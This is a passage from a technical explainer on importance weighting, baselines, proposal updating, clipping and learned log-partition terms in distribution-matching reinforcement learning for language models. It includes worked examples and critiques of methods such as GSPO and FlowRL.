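| Combined, science | 0.68 → 0.70 | 1.52 → 1.41 |

Satisfaction improved on seven of the ten tasks, but the average gain was only 0.003 because of the large drop on politics words. Average divergence, which training is meant to minimize, fell from 1.72 to 1.43. The paper claims that divergence improved on all ten tasks, but its own table shows that it clearly worsened on the combined sports task.

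The divergences on the combined tasks are doubtful. For the science task, the paper reports a divergence of 0.00 for the untrained model, which would mean the model already matched the target, but its satisfaction score was 0.09. Korbak and colleagues estimated these divergences by importance sampling, so uneven weights affect the measurements as well as the training.

The evidence for the baseline is stronger with small batches. On the "amazing" task with a batch size of 256, the model trained with the baseline reached 50% satisfaction after about 1 million samples, while the model trained without it never did. With the baseline and a batch size of 2,048, reaching 50% took about 4 million samples. By making the gradient less noisy, the baseline allowed smaller batches, which used fewer samples in total.

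Korbak and colleagues also measured the gradient variance on two tasks, with three random seeds each, and found it lower with the baseline on both. At most about one in a thousand of the original model's texts contains "amazing", so by the arithmetic above, subtracting Z on the first step removes at most about 0.1% of the mean squared weight. The improvement on the "amazing" task must therefore come mainly from later in training.

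### Other divergences

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extended the idea to any f-divergence. Each divergence multiplies the score by a different function of p/π_θ, and subtracting a constant from that multiplier never adds bias on fresh samples. For the forward KL, the multiplier is p/π_θ itself, which always averages 1, so the baseline is 1. For the others, Go and colleagues used a running average as the baseline. When they trained GPT-2 small to include the word "amazing", a baseline helped with all four divergences tested, and it helped most with the reverse KL.

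Even with its baseline and a batch size of 2,048, the forward KL had very noisy multipliers and performed worse than the other divergences. Across four word tasks, its final average satisfaction was 45%, against 66% for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure whose multiplier is log(1 + p/π_θ) − log 2. At the start of the running example, that multiplier is 2.96 for a correct response, compared with 37.6 for the forward KL, because the logarithm shrinks the rare large weight that a baseline barely changes. Go and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but those runs compared divergences and did not test the effect of the baseline.

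### The baseline with the least variance

The mean weight is generally not the best constant to subtract. Write g for the score and b for the baseline. On fresh samples, the variance of (w − b)g, summed over the parameters, is

E[(w − b)² ‖g‖²] − ‖E[w · g]‖².

The second term does not depend on b. Setting the derivative of the first to zero gives

b* = E[w ‖g‖²] / E[‖g‖²],

an average of the weights in which responses with larger scores count for more. Korbak and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for ordinary rewards, credit it to work from 2001, and point out that it equals the plain mean when the reward and the squared size of the score are uncorrelated. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) adds the exact cost of using any other baseline, which is an extra variance of E[‖g‖²] · (b − b*)².

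At the start of the running example, the one-parameter policy's score is 0.98 for a correct response and −0.02 for a wrong one. Correct responses also have the large weights, so b* is 145.5, far above Z.

| Baseline | Variance of the gradient from one response |
|---|---|
| None | 414.7 |
| Z = 3.95 | 392.5 |
| b* = 145.5 | 0 |

With b*, a correct response has a multiplier of 2.95 and a wrong one −144.5. Multiplied by their scores, both give 2.89, the true gradient, so a single response of either kind gives the exact answer. This depends on having one parameter and two outcomes. In a language model, different responses change different parameters, and no single baseline can make all their contributions equal. The scores of correct and wrong responses may also differ much less in size. If the squared score of a correct response were ten times that of a wrong one, b* would be 26.0, and subtracting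 it would remove 18% of the mean squared gradient, compared with 5% for subtracting Z.

The optimal baseline is hard to compute because it depends on the size of each response's score. *DORA* (2026), which describes a system for training language models on partly outdated responses, writes this baseline as the mean reward plus a correction for the link between reward and score size, and calls the correction generally impractical to compute for generated text. A standard training program computes only the summed gradient for the whole batch, not a separate gradient for each response. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that accumulates the quantities it needs in a single backward pass. They also derive the optimal baseline for old responses, which depends on both the staleness ratios and the score sizes.

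### Estimating the baseline from the same batch

In the proofs above, the baseline is a fixed number. It must be independent of the response it is applied to, but it need not be accurate, because using any constant c in place of Z, or c · π_θ/q off-policy, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The detailed algorithm of Korbak and colleagues meets the independence condition by updating the running average of Ẑ only after training on the batch.

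Suppose instead that Ẑ is the average weight of the current batch of N fresh responses. Each response then contributes 1/N of its own weight to its baseline. The products of one response's weight with another's score average to zero, and what remains is

E[(1/N) Σ_i (w_i − Ẑ) · g_i] = (1 − 1/N) · E[w · g].

The gradient is multiplied by 1 − 1/N, which shrinks it without changing its direction. With eight responses per prompt, the gradient is 12.5% too small on every prompt, and a slightly higher learning rate corrects this.

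Off-policy, the bias is −E_q[w · (π_θ/q) · g] / N, which can point in a different direction from the true gradient. Suppose again that the policy is at the target and each batch has eight responses from the reference model. In a batch with one correct response, Ẑ is 19.4 and that response's staleness ratio is 37.6, so its multiplier is 148.4 − 19.4 · 37.6 = −582, and the update makes it much less likely. Averaged over all batches, the bias is −3.4, which pushes the policy away from the target more strongly than it was first pushed toward it.

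Leaving the current response out of the average fixes both cases. The baseline for response i becomes the average weight of the other N − 1 responses, multiplied by response i's staleness ratio if the samples are old. The other responses are independent of response i, so the proof for a fixed baseline applies. In the batch just described, the other seven weights are all 1, so the correct response's multiplier is 148.4 − 37.6 = 111, and the bias over all batches is zero. Off-policy noise still remains, because a baseline from seven uneven weights is rarely close to Z.

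On fresh samples, leaving the current response out of the baseline adds very little variance. The resulting gradient estimate equals the sample covariance between weights and scores, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) compares the variance of such an estimate with that of a fixed baseline. By its formula, the variance for eight responses at the start of the running example is 49.4, compared with 49.1 if Z is known exactly. A fixed baseline can be much worse than the covariance if it is far from the optimum. At the target, all weights are equal, so the leave-one-out baseline is exactly Z and the noise disappears, whereas a stored estimate of twice the true Z would leave as much noise as no baseline.

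*Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines this correction with the optimal baseline by weighting each of the other responses by the squared size of its score. The method was designed for penalized rewards, but it also works for importance weights. It cannot help when the other responses are all wrong, which happens 87% of the time with seven others at a 2% pass rate. Their average importance weight is then 1 regardless of how the formula weights them, while the optimal baseline for the one-parameter policy is 145.5.

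## Choosing and updating the proposal

A proposal q must give nonzero probability to every response the target favors, because importance weights can correct only for sampled responses. It must also produce those responses often enough that a typical batch contains several. The choice of proposal can greatly affect performance. For example, DISA's average score fell by 28 points when a smaller model was the proposal.

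In the running example, one possible proposal is right 30% of the time and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct responses and among wrong ones. Its CV² is 0.97, compared with 27.3 for the reference model, and its ESS fraction is 51% instead of 3.5%. Estimating Z to within 10% takes about 100 responses instead of 2,700.

More accuracy does not always help. A proposal of this kind with accuracy a has

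1 + CV² = 0.565/a + 0.062/(1 − a),

which is smallest at the target's own accuracy of 75%. At 99%, CV² is back up to 5.7. Wrong responses still make up a quarter of the target, but the proposal rarely writes one, and each has a weight of 98.

Accuracy also doesn't show which correct responses the proposal produces. Suppose another proposal is right 30% of the time but gives the rare solution a probability of only 0.01%, where the reference model gives it 0.5%. Its CV² is 353, far higher than the reference model's. Yet 99% of batches of 100 responses would not contain the rare solution, and the ESS fraction computed from those batches would be about 57%, higher than the good proposal's.

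### Holding the proposal fixed

Distributional policy gradients, the forward-KL method of Parshakova and colleagues, come in two versions. The on-policy version draws every response from the current policy and weights it by P/π_θ, so the proposal changes with each update. In early experiments this version had trouble converging, which Parshakova and colleagues attribute partly to the constantly changing sampling distribution. They give no measurements, but on-policy training could fail if a few noisy updates make the policy nearly stop writing the rare solution. The solution would then also disappear from the training data, and its weight would be enormous when it reappeared.

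The off-policy version separates the two roles:

1. Set both the proposal q and the policy π_θ to the initial model.
2. Draw responses from q. For each one, change the parameters by the learning rate times (P/q) · ∇log π_θ.
3. After a number of responses, compare π_θ with q on held-out texts. If π_θ gives them a higher probability, copy it into q. Otherwise keep the old q.
4. Return to step 2.

A bad series of updates can therefore damage the policy without damaging the data it learns from next.

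Parshakova and colleagues tested this version on random strings of 30 binary symbols, each containing a fixed pattern of 13 or more symbols. They first trained a small recurrent network on between 500 and 20,000 such strings. They then trained the policy to match a target that multiplied the network's probabilities by a factor that depended mainly on whether the pattern was present. The table gives averages over several patterns and random seeds. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability of held-out strings, so lower is better.

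| Training strings | Pattern frequency, relative to the initial model | Cross-entropy, relative to the initial model | Cross-entropy, relative to the true process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 282 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| 5,000 | 35 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 20,000 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

A 282-fold increase means that the pattern appeared in fewer than 0.4% of the initial model's strings in at least some runs, so the method worked despite a poor first proposal. The target was simple enough for rejection sampling, so the weighted method could be compared with ordinary training on exact samples. The weighted method's cross-entropy was within 2% of that benchmark at every size. These results do not include the on-policy version, so they don't measure how much the fixed proposal helped.

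### Comparing the policy with the proposal

Step 3 needs held-out texts from the distribution the policy should match, and a reward-defined target comes with none. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, replaced the comparison with an estimate of the KL divergence from the target. It uses the responses and weights already at hand:

KL(p‖π_θ) ≈ −log Ẑ + (1/(N Ẑ)) Σ_i w_i log[P(y_i) / π_θ(y_i)],

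where Ẑ is a running average over all iterations so far. The same formula with q in place of π_θ estimates KL(p‖q), and the policy becomes the new proposal if its divergence is lower. This is the KL-adaptive version of the algorithm.

Subtracting one estimate from the other gives

KL(p‖π_θ) − KL(p‖q) ≈ (1/(N Ẑ)) Σ_i w_i log[q(y_i) / π_θ(y_i)].

The term log Ẑ has canceled, and dividing by Ẑ cannot change the sign, so an error in Ẑ has no effect on the decision. The decision depends on whether the policy gives the sampled responses a higher weighted log-likelihood than the proposal does. Training has just raised the policy's weighted log-likelihood, and the detailed algorithm uses the same samples for training and for this comparison, which favors the policy.

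Khalifa and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed proposals by training GPT-2 to include a given word in every text. They tested "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which GPT-2 uses in about one text in 100, 1,000 and 10,000, respectively. Over 10,000 updates with three random seeds, the adaptive versions converged much faster, and the difference grew as the word became rarer. For "Vampire", a fixed proposal supplies about one useful text in 10,000 throughout training, while an updated one supplies more as the policy learns. Using total variation distance instead of KL divergence to decide when to update the proposal made little difference.

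The comparison is circular because its samples come from the proposal being tested. In the running example, 85% of batches of eight responses from the reference model contain no correct response. On such a batch, a policy with 10% accuracy looks worse than the reference model because it gives wrong responses less probability, while a policy with 1% accuracy looks better and would become the new proposal. Larger batches fix this case, since a few hundred responses nearly always include a correct one.

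They don't help if the proposal never produces the rare solution. The estimate of Z then settles at 3.21 instead of 3.95, and training leads to a policy that gives the common solution 69% of the time and wrong answers 31%. Yet the policy's estimated divergence from the target is exactly zero. Khalifa and colleagues require q to cover everything that p covers. A language model formally meets this requirement because it gives every token some probability, but a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost never be sampled. Li and colleagues report a similar failure in real training, where some of their runs collapsed with no sign in the KL divergence measured on text from the outdated sampler.

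### Mixing in the reference model

One protection is to draw a fraction λ of the responses from the reference model, whatever the state of q. The proposal becomes

q_mix = (1 − λ) q + λ π_ref ≥ λ π_ref,

and the weight has an upper bound:

w = P / q_mix ≤ π_ref e^(βr) / (λ π_ref) = e^(βr) / λ.

With λ = 0.1, β = 5 and rewards of at most 1, no weight can exceed 1,484. By the same reasoning, 1 + CV² is at most 10 times its value for the reference model and at most 1.11 times its value for q. The mixture lowers CV² from 353 to 60 for the proposal that had almost lost the rare solution, and raises it only from 0.97 to 1.16 for the good proposal with 30% accuracy. It adds little computation, because computing P already requires the reference model's probability.

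The bound holds only if the program chooses one model for the whole response and computes every weight with the full mixture probability, whichever model generated the text. Mixing at each token gives a bound of e^(βr) / λ^T for a response of T tokens, which is too large to be useful for long text. GFlowNet training commonly mixes the policy with a uniform distribution at each step. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) points out that this mixture can reach every object in theory but can still miss whole groups of high-reward objects.

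Dall'Antonia and colleagues instead train a second sampler to find high-reward objects that the main model produces too rarely. An object counts as adequately sampled if its probability under the main model, multiplied by the learned constant, is at least a chosen fraction of its reward. The main model then trains on its own samples and the second sampler's. They report faster discovery of varied high-reward objects on tasks such as peptide design, but they did not test language models. The second sampler also learns mostly from its own samples, so it too can miss a region.

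### Raising β in stages

A method can also approach a sharp target through milder ones. If the policy has matched the target for some β and serves as the proposal for the target at β + Δ, the weights are proportional to e^(Δr), as if the inverse temperature were Δ. For rewards between 0 and 1, CV² is at most sinh²(Δ/2), which is 0.27 for Δ = 1. In the running example, five stages with Δ = 1 reach the original target.

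| Stage | Accuracy at the start | CV² |
|---|---|---|
| β from 0 to 1 | 2% | 0.05 |
| β from 1 to 2 | 5% | 0.12 |
| β from 2 to 3 | 13% | 0.22 |
| β from 3 to 4 | 29% | 0.27 |
| β from 4 to 5 | 53% | 0.20 |

The gain is larger for normally distributed rewards. With βσ = 3, a single step gives a CV² of 8,100, while six equal steps give a CV² of 0.28 each.

However, stages do not make the first correct response easier to find. With Z subtracted as a baseline, the gradient from one reference response has a standard deviation 6.9 times its mean at both β = 1 and β = 5, because the smaller weights reduce the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. Stages help once the policy has begun to improve, if it gets close to each target before the next stage begins. The constant changes at every stage, so any running average of Ẑ has to start again.

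Methods that reset the reference model to the current policy, as OAPL does, in effect raise β in stages. If the current policy has reached the target, which is proportional to π_ref · e^(βr), the next target is proportional to π_ref · e^(2βr), where π_ref is the original reference model.

### Replaying earlier responses

In the forward-KL gradient, the weight P/q does not depend on the current policy, so a stored batch remains valid however much the policy changes, as long as it includes each response's probability under the proposal that generated it. Only the baseline term, Z · π_θ/q, needs updating. However, old batches give noisier gradient estimates because they come from a worse proposal.

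Keeping only the good responses makes Ẑ too high if the program weights them as ordinary reference samples. Suppose every batch of eight in the running example contains seven new reference responses and one stored correct one. The average of Ẑ rises from 3.95 to 22, which makes the estimate of log Z about 1.7 too high. The correct weight for the stored response must include the probability of picking that text from storage. If the store holds 1,000 texts, that probability is 1/1,000, while the reference model's probability of writing the exact text may be below 10^−100. The correct weight is then practically zero, because a single text contributes almost nothing to Z.

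Selected replay suits the trajectory balance loss better because, with an exact log Z, the loss's minimizer doesn't depend on how often each response appears. Asynchronous trajectory balance uses this property.

Reusing a small set of texts can also lead to memorization. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 4,100 of its own texts that contained a required word. When the loss on held-out texts was lowest, the word appeared in 56% of the model's outputs. Further training raised that share only by overfitting.

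### Truncating the weights

Capping every weight at a limit c reduces their variance but biases the estimate of Z downward by the average amount cut off, E_q[max(w − c, 0)]. With the reference model as proposal and c = 50, the weight of a correct response falls from 148.4 to 50. The variance of the weights drops by 89%, from 425.9 to 47.1, but their mean drops by half, from 3.95 to 1.98. Whether capping is worthwhile depends on the number of responses sampled.

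| Responses | Root-mean-square error of Ẑ, no cap | With a cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 185% | 79% |
| 100 | 52% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 50% |

The cap also changes what the policy learns. *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) analyzes such changes using the identity that sampling from q and applying a modified weight φ(w) is the same as averaging over a distribution proportional to q · φ(w). With the cap of 50, forward-KL training therefore fits a distribution in which 51% of responses are correct, instead of 75%. This is the original target with β lowered from 5 to log 50 ≈ 3.9. Taking the square root of every weight would halve β.

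Updating the proposal can remove the bias. Once a policy with 51% accuracy becomes the proposal, correct responses have a weight of 5.9. The cap no longer affects them, and training can continue to 75% accuracy. Truncation then works like raising β in stages.

### The staleness ratio

Methods that need samples from the current policy, including policy gradients and the reverse KL, have to correct old responses with the staleness ratio π_θ/π_old. A whole response's ratio is a product over its tokens, so its spread grows quickly with length. If token log ratios again vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical response of 4,000 tokens gets a weight of two billionths. The weights average 1 only because of responses with enormous ratios, which are too rare to appear in any batch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes uncapped weighting as infeasible on long responses for this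 reason.

PPO and GRPO multiply each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this ratio corrects the choice of the next token but not the distribution of the text before it. Suppose the first token of a solution selects one of two methods, and the policy now selects method A 50% of the time, up from 10%. Later tokens of method A still get 10% of the total weight, when they should get 50%.

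Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed GSPO for the Qwen models in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. GSPO applies one ratio to the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. They argue that a token ratio cannot correct a distribution from a single sampled token. This argument is weak, because importance weights work on average over a batch, and GSPO also has only one sample per ratio. Their evidence from mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, is more convincing. In a 30-billion-parameter model, one update changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same response, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. GSPO trained that model without the special procedure that GRPO needed.

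By the identity above, each choice of weight averages the gradient over a different distribution.

| Weight on a response of T tokens from π_old | Distribution used |
|---|---|
| Whole-response ratio | π_θ |
| Whole-response ratio capped at c | The smaller of π_θ and c · π_old |
| Token ratio | Earlier text from π_old, next token from π_θ |
| Geometric mean | π_old^(1−1/T) · π_θ^(1/T) |
| None | π_old |

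For a 1,000-token response, the geometric mean gives the old policy an exponent of 0.999, so GSPO barely reweights the response. Chen and colleagues criticize this dependence on length. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also classifies the token ratio and GSPO's ratio as biased, and the whole-response ratio as unbiased but high in variance.

The choice of importance ratio also affects whether an error in log Z cancels. An unclipped token ratio keeps the average score at zero, because the weighted scores of the possible next tokens cancel after any given text. Clipping and dividing by the response length disturb this. The geometric mean barely restores the zero average, so an error in log Z can bias the update even though it would be harmless on fresh samples.

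### Clipping

GSPO corrects mainly by clipping, which discards responses whose probability has already moved far in the intended direction. Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO's token ratios. Under GSPO's limits, a good 1,000-token response stops contributing once its probability has risen by 49%, and a bad one once its probability has fallen by 26%. In the running example, a correct response of that length would drop out before the policy's accuracy had doubled from 2% to 4%. At 8,000 tokens, a good response can become about 25 times as likely before it drops out.

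Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet improved the model more with the same amount of computation. They conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. The two methods differ in both the importance ratio and the clipping, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

Clipping limits the ratio on only one side, which depends on whether the response is good or bad. A good response that the policy has become less likely to write is still weighted by its small ratio, so at a ratio of 0.01 it gets a hundredth of the normal weight even though it should be reinforced. A bad response that has become more likely is weighted by its large ratio, with no upper limit. Chen and colleagues replace clipping with two smooth functions of the whole-response ratio W. The function for good responses stays above zero as W approaches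 0, and the function for bad responses falls to zero at both extremes. Their method had higher late training scores than every clipped method in all six settings tested, and higher scores than VESPO in five. However, because good and bad responses get weights from different functions, the gradient no longer corresponds to an average over a single distribution, and a constant baseline does not cancel.

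### When two programs disagree

Even with identical parameters, the generating and training programs give different probabilities because they round numbers and order calculations differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) finds that the average difference in token probability is small but that the largest can reach 1.0. In that case, one program gives the token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0, and a single such token can make the probability ratio for the entire response unusable.

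Zheng and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that GSPO tolerates these differences well enough to use the generating program's probabilities directly. If the two programs differed by an average of 0.02 nats per token, for example, the geometric mean would shift by 2%, about 50 times the distance from 1 to GSPO's upper limit.

Li and colleagues tested corrections for the two sources separately. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. The sampler used low-precision numbers, kept the initial parameters throughout, or did both. One correction, score centering, subtracts the sampler's average score at each position, which restores the zero average without a ratio. Training on fresh samples raised test accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%.

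| Correction | Low precision | Old parameters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Token ratio capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Capped ratio and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

The test used only 64 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast between the first two columns is clear. Rounding differences stay about the same size during training, and removing their average effect is enough. A gap caused by old parameters grows with each update, and the error it leaves in one update widens the gap for the next. Once the sampler was 40 steps out of date, no correction in the table came close to the accuracy of fresh samples. *Beyond Precision* similarly reports that capping or discarding ratios sometimes only postpones a collapse.

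Li and colleagues therefore also replace the sampler's parameters with the current ones whenever the ESS fraction of the staleness ratio falls below one half, because the old samples have then become too unrepresentative to correct. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this prevented collapses that clipping alone did not. Parshakova and colleagues instead replace the proposal when the policy has become better than the current proposal.

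## Learning the log-partition term with the policy

A method can learn the log Z(x) term in the trajectory balance loss along with the policy, instead of estimating it separately. It can treat log Z(x) as a trainable number or the output of a small network, and update it by gradient descent on the same squared residual that trains the policy. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the loss in this form.

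### What the learned value tracks

Write z for the learned value. The residual is then δ = z + log π_θ − log P, and the derivative of δ² with respect to z is 2δ. Averaged over the sampled responses, it equals

2(z − m), where m is the average of log P(y|x) − log π_θ(y|x).

Each step therefore moves z toward m. On fresh samples, the expected value of m is

log Z(x) − KL(π_θ‖p),

so z heads for a value that is too low until the policy matches the target. In the running example, m changes with the policy's accuracy as follows, while log Z stays at 1.37.

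| Accuracy of the policy | Expected m |
|---|---|
| 2% (the reference model) | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 1.23 |
| 75% (the target) | 1.37 |

The expected value of m is also β times the KL-penalized reward that the current policy earns on the prompt. The learned term therefore resembles the critic in PPO, a network that predicts the policy's future reward and supplies a baseline. On fresh samples, z acts only as a baseline, so a value below log Z does not change the expected gradient.

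The value of z matters more when training on old responses. If the policy is flexible enough and the samples cover every response, the residuals are all zero exactly when the policy matches the target distribution and z equals the true log Z. Training z can therefore correct an error that would remain if z were frozen.

But the correction can be slow. In the running example, if the policy trains only on reference responses and z is too low by 1, the policy settles at the 37% accuracy calculated earlier. It fits the wrong responses almost perfectly, and these are 98% of the samples, so the average residual is only −0.09. With a step size of 0.05, z rises by about 0.009 per visit to the prompt. The rise slows as the error shrinks, so halving the error takes more than 50 visits, even if the policy refits completely after each one.

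### From one number to a network

The original GFlowNet setting has a single target distribution, so one trainable number is enough to estimate the log-partition term. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) applied GFlowNet training to language models in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, treating a chain of thought as a latent variable to sample. When a model is trained on many prompts, each one has its own normalizing constant.

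According to *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), *Flow of Reasoning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses one trainable number, z, to estimate log Z for all prompts. For the three prompts in the first section's table, with reference accuracies of 0.1%, 2% and 50%, log Z is 0.14, 1.37 and 4.31. The average, 1.94, is 1.8 too high for the hardest prompt and 2.4 too low for the easiest. If z stayed at 1.94 and the policy were trained only on responses from the reference model, accuracy on the hardest prompt would rise to 86%, while the target is 13%.

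FlowRL estimates log Z with a three-layer network whose layers are each as wide as the language model's hidden layers. The network's input is the average of the language model's final-layer hidden states over the prompt's tokens. Zhu and colleagues took the three-layer design and their β of 15 from earlier work on generating varied attacks against language models.

*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) adapts this network but feeds it only the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The method uses no correctness reward. For reasoning tasks, its target raises the reference model's probability of each response to a power, usually 4, which favors responses to which that model already assigns high probability.

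### How far the learned value lags

Suppose a run takes 400 steps with 128 prompts each, drawn from a set of 17,000. Each prompt then comes up about three times. If every prompt has its own z and the step size is 0.05, each visit closes 10% of the gap between z and m. After three visits, 73% of the gap remains. Halving the original gap takes about seven visits. The mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues use 512 prompts per step for up to 300 steps, which gives about nine visits per prompt and would leave 39% of the gap. m also keeps changing as the policy improves.

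This calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Language model training usually uses Adam or a variant, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, regardless of the gradient's size. At FlowRL's learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a single trainable number would move by only about 0.0004 in 400 steps, so it needs its own, much higher learning rate. A network's output can move much further at the same rate because small changes in millions of weights add up.

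A shared network also learns from every prompt in every batch. If each step removes 10% of the remaining error in its average output, only 0.5% of the initial error is left after 50 steps. Differences between prompts take longer to learn, and the network can learn them only if its input contains information about how well the policy will do on each prompt.

In *PowerFlow*, Chen and colleagues initialize the network's output near a value calculated from the reference model's token probabilities on the first batch. Without this initialization, warm-up took about ten more steps and final performance was comparable, which suggests that the overall level of the output adjusts quickly. Liu and colleagues argue that a newly initialized network remains effectively random for most of a short run, which may still be true of differences between prompts.

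### The cost of a wrong value

At the start of the running example, the mean squared residual has its minimum, 0.49, at z = 0.10. Adding 10 to z raises it to about 100, but with fresh samples the expected gradient for the one-parameter policy is −0.196 in both cases.

At z = 10.1, the residual is 10.1 for a wrong response and 5.1 for a correct one. Both are positive, so the update lowers the probability of every response in the batch, including the correct ones. Over many batches, these effects cancel except for the part that favors correct responses. If the scores of all responses were equally large, a typical contribution to the gradient would be 14 times larger than at z = 0.10, and reaching the same precision would take about 200 times as many responses.

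This effect is small for the one-parameter policy because its score for a wrong response is only −0.02. The policy's gradient from one response has a standard deviation of 1.34 at the best z and 1.46 with the extra 10. In a language model, a wrong response can have as large a score as a correct one.

### FlowRL's loss

FlowRL makes three changes to the trajectory balance loss. For each response it minimizes

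W_clip · [log Z_φ(x) + (1/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) − β r̂ − (1/|y|) log π_ref(y|x)]².

Here φ is the network's weights and |y| is the number of tokens in the response. As in DISA, r̂ is the reward normalized by the mean and standard deviation of its rollout group. W_clip is the staleness ratio of the whole response, clipped to the range [1 − ε, 1 + ε]. The training program treats it as a constant.

Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by length because sums over as many as 8,000 tokens made the gradients explode. In their test with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the staleness ratio lowered average accuracy from 35.6% to 26.7%. This drop is surprisingly large, since the ratio changes each contribution by at most about 20% with a typical ε of about 0.2. The limit fixes the weight but keeps the response in the gradient, unlike PPO's clipping.

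Normalizing the rewards leaves the network almost nothing to learn. Since r̂ averages zero within every group, the best z for a group is minus the average per-token log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. If that average is 0.05 nats, the best z is −0.05 for easy and hard prompts alike. FlowRL's network therefore does not estimate the partition function of the target defined in the first section, for which the true log Z is 11.09 in the running example at β = 15.

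The normalized reward also dominates the gradient. On the first step the policy equals the reference model, so the two log-probabilities cancel. If z is zero, the gradient for each response is

−2β r̂ · (1/|y|) · ∇log π_θ(y|x).

GRPO, as Zhu and colleagues write it, multiplies the same length-normalized score by the same r̂. FlowRL's first update is therefore 2β = 30 times GRPO's, but an Adam-type optimizer largely removes such a constant factor. The reference term grows later, as the policy drifts from the reference model, but a drift of 0.05 nats per token is still tiny beside a reward term of typical size 15. The reference term acts without the reward term only when all the responses in a group have the same reward. It is therefore hard to attribute FlowRL's results to distribution matching.

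Dividing by length changes the target too. A zero residual now requires

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(|y| · (β r̂ − z)).

Liu and colleagues point out that if all responses have the same length, this target has the original form with an inverse temperature of |y|β. For 1,000-token responses and β = 15, the inverse temperature is 15,000, which leaves wrong answers with almost no probability.

When lengths differ, the target shifts probability toward longer correct responses. Suppose correct responses make up 2% of the reference model's output, half of them 500 tokens long and half 1,500. With a fixed 0/1 reward, a policy with zero residuals would write the long solutions 95% of the time and the short ones 5%, although the reference model produces them equally often. Liu and colleagues consider the distortion mild because lengths vary only modestly within a group, but in this example a threefold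 difference is enough to suppress the short solutions.

### What FlowRL achieved

FlowRL beat GRPO on mathematics by ten points with the 32-billion-parameter model, but by only three with the 7-billion-parameter model (35.6% against 32.5%). With the smaller model, it trailed GRPO by ten points on AMC 2023, one of the six benchmarks. Raising β from 5 to 15 increased the smaller model's average accuracy under FlowRL from 31.3% to 35.6%, and a β of 30 gave 35.1%.

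FlowRL was ahead on all three programming benchmarks. The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model.

| Method | LiveCodeBench accuracy | Codeforces rating | HumanEval+ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.7% | 887 | 80.9% |
| GRPO | 32.8% | 1,314 | 80.1% |
| PPO | 35.1% | 1,403 | 82.3% |
| FlowRL | 37.4% | 1,549 | 83.3% |

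Zhu and colleagues measured the variety of solutions by asking GPT-4o-mini to rate sets of 16 from 1 to 5, and FlowRL's rating was nearly double that of the best baseline. The size of this advantage varies between studies. With similar instructions and a different judge, Liu and colleagues measured 2.64 for FlowRL and 1.21 for GRPO, while Wang and colleagues measured 3.40 and 3.02 in the DISA experiments.

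### Replacing the network with random noise

Liu and colleagues tested whether FlowRL needs its log-partition network. They replaced the network's output with random draws from a normal distribution (mean 0.5, standard deviation 1) chosen to match the values the network had produced. If the network supplied useful information about each prompt, accuracy should have fallen.

| Benchmark | 7B, learned | 7B, noise | 32B, learned | 32B, noise |
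|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 21.9 | 16.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 54.5 | 62.7 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| MATH-500 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 72.9 |
| Minerva | 31.4 | 26.3 | 38.2 | 27.8 |
| Olympiad | 34.6 | 37.3 | 51.8 | 41.5 |
| Average | 35.63 | 36.19 | 48.39 | 44.73 |

The paper's main text presents only the result for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where noise did slightly better. The result for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where noise did 3.7 points worse, is in an appendix.

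We should expect the 7-billion-parameter result from FlowRL's loss. At the start of training, if z is zero, normalized rewards and β = 15 give a mean squared residual of 225 for any group with both correct and wrong responses. The noise adds only 1.25. Because each draw is independent of the response, the noise also leaves the expected gradient nearly unchanged on fresh samples. The test therefore shows that FlowRL's network contributes little at this size, but learning log Z could still be useful in a loss that keeps the original rewards, where there is something to learn and errors in z can be larger than the reward term.

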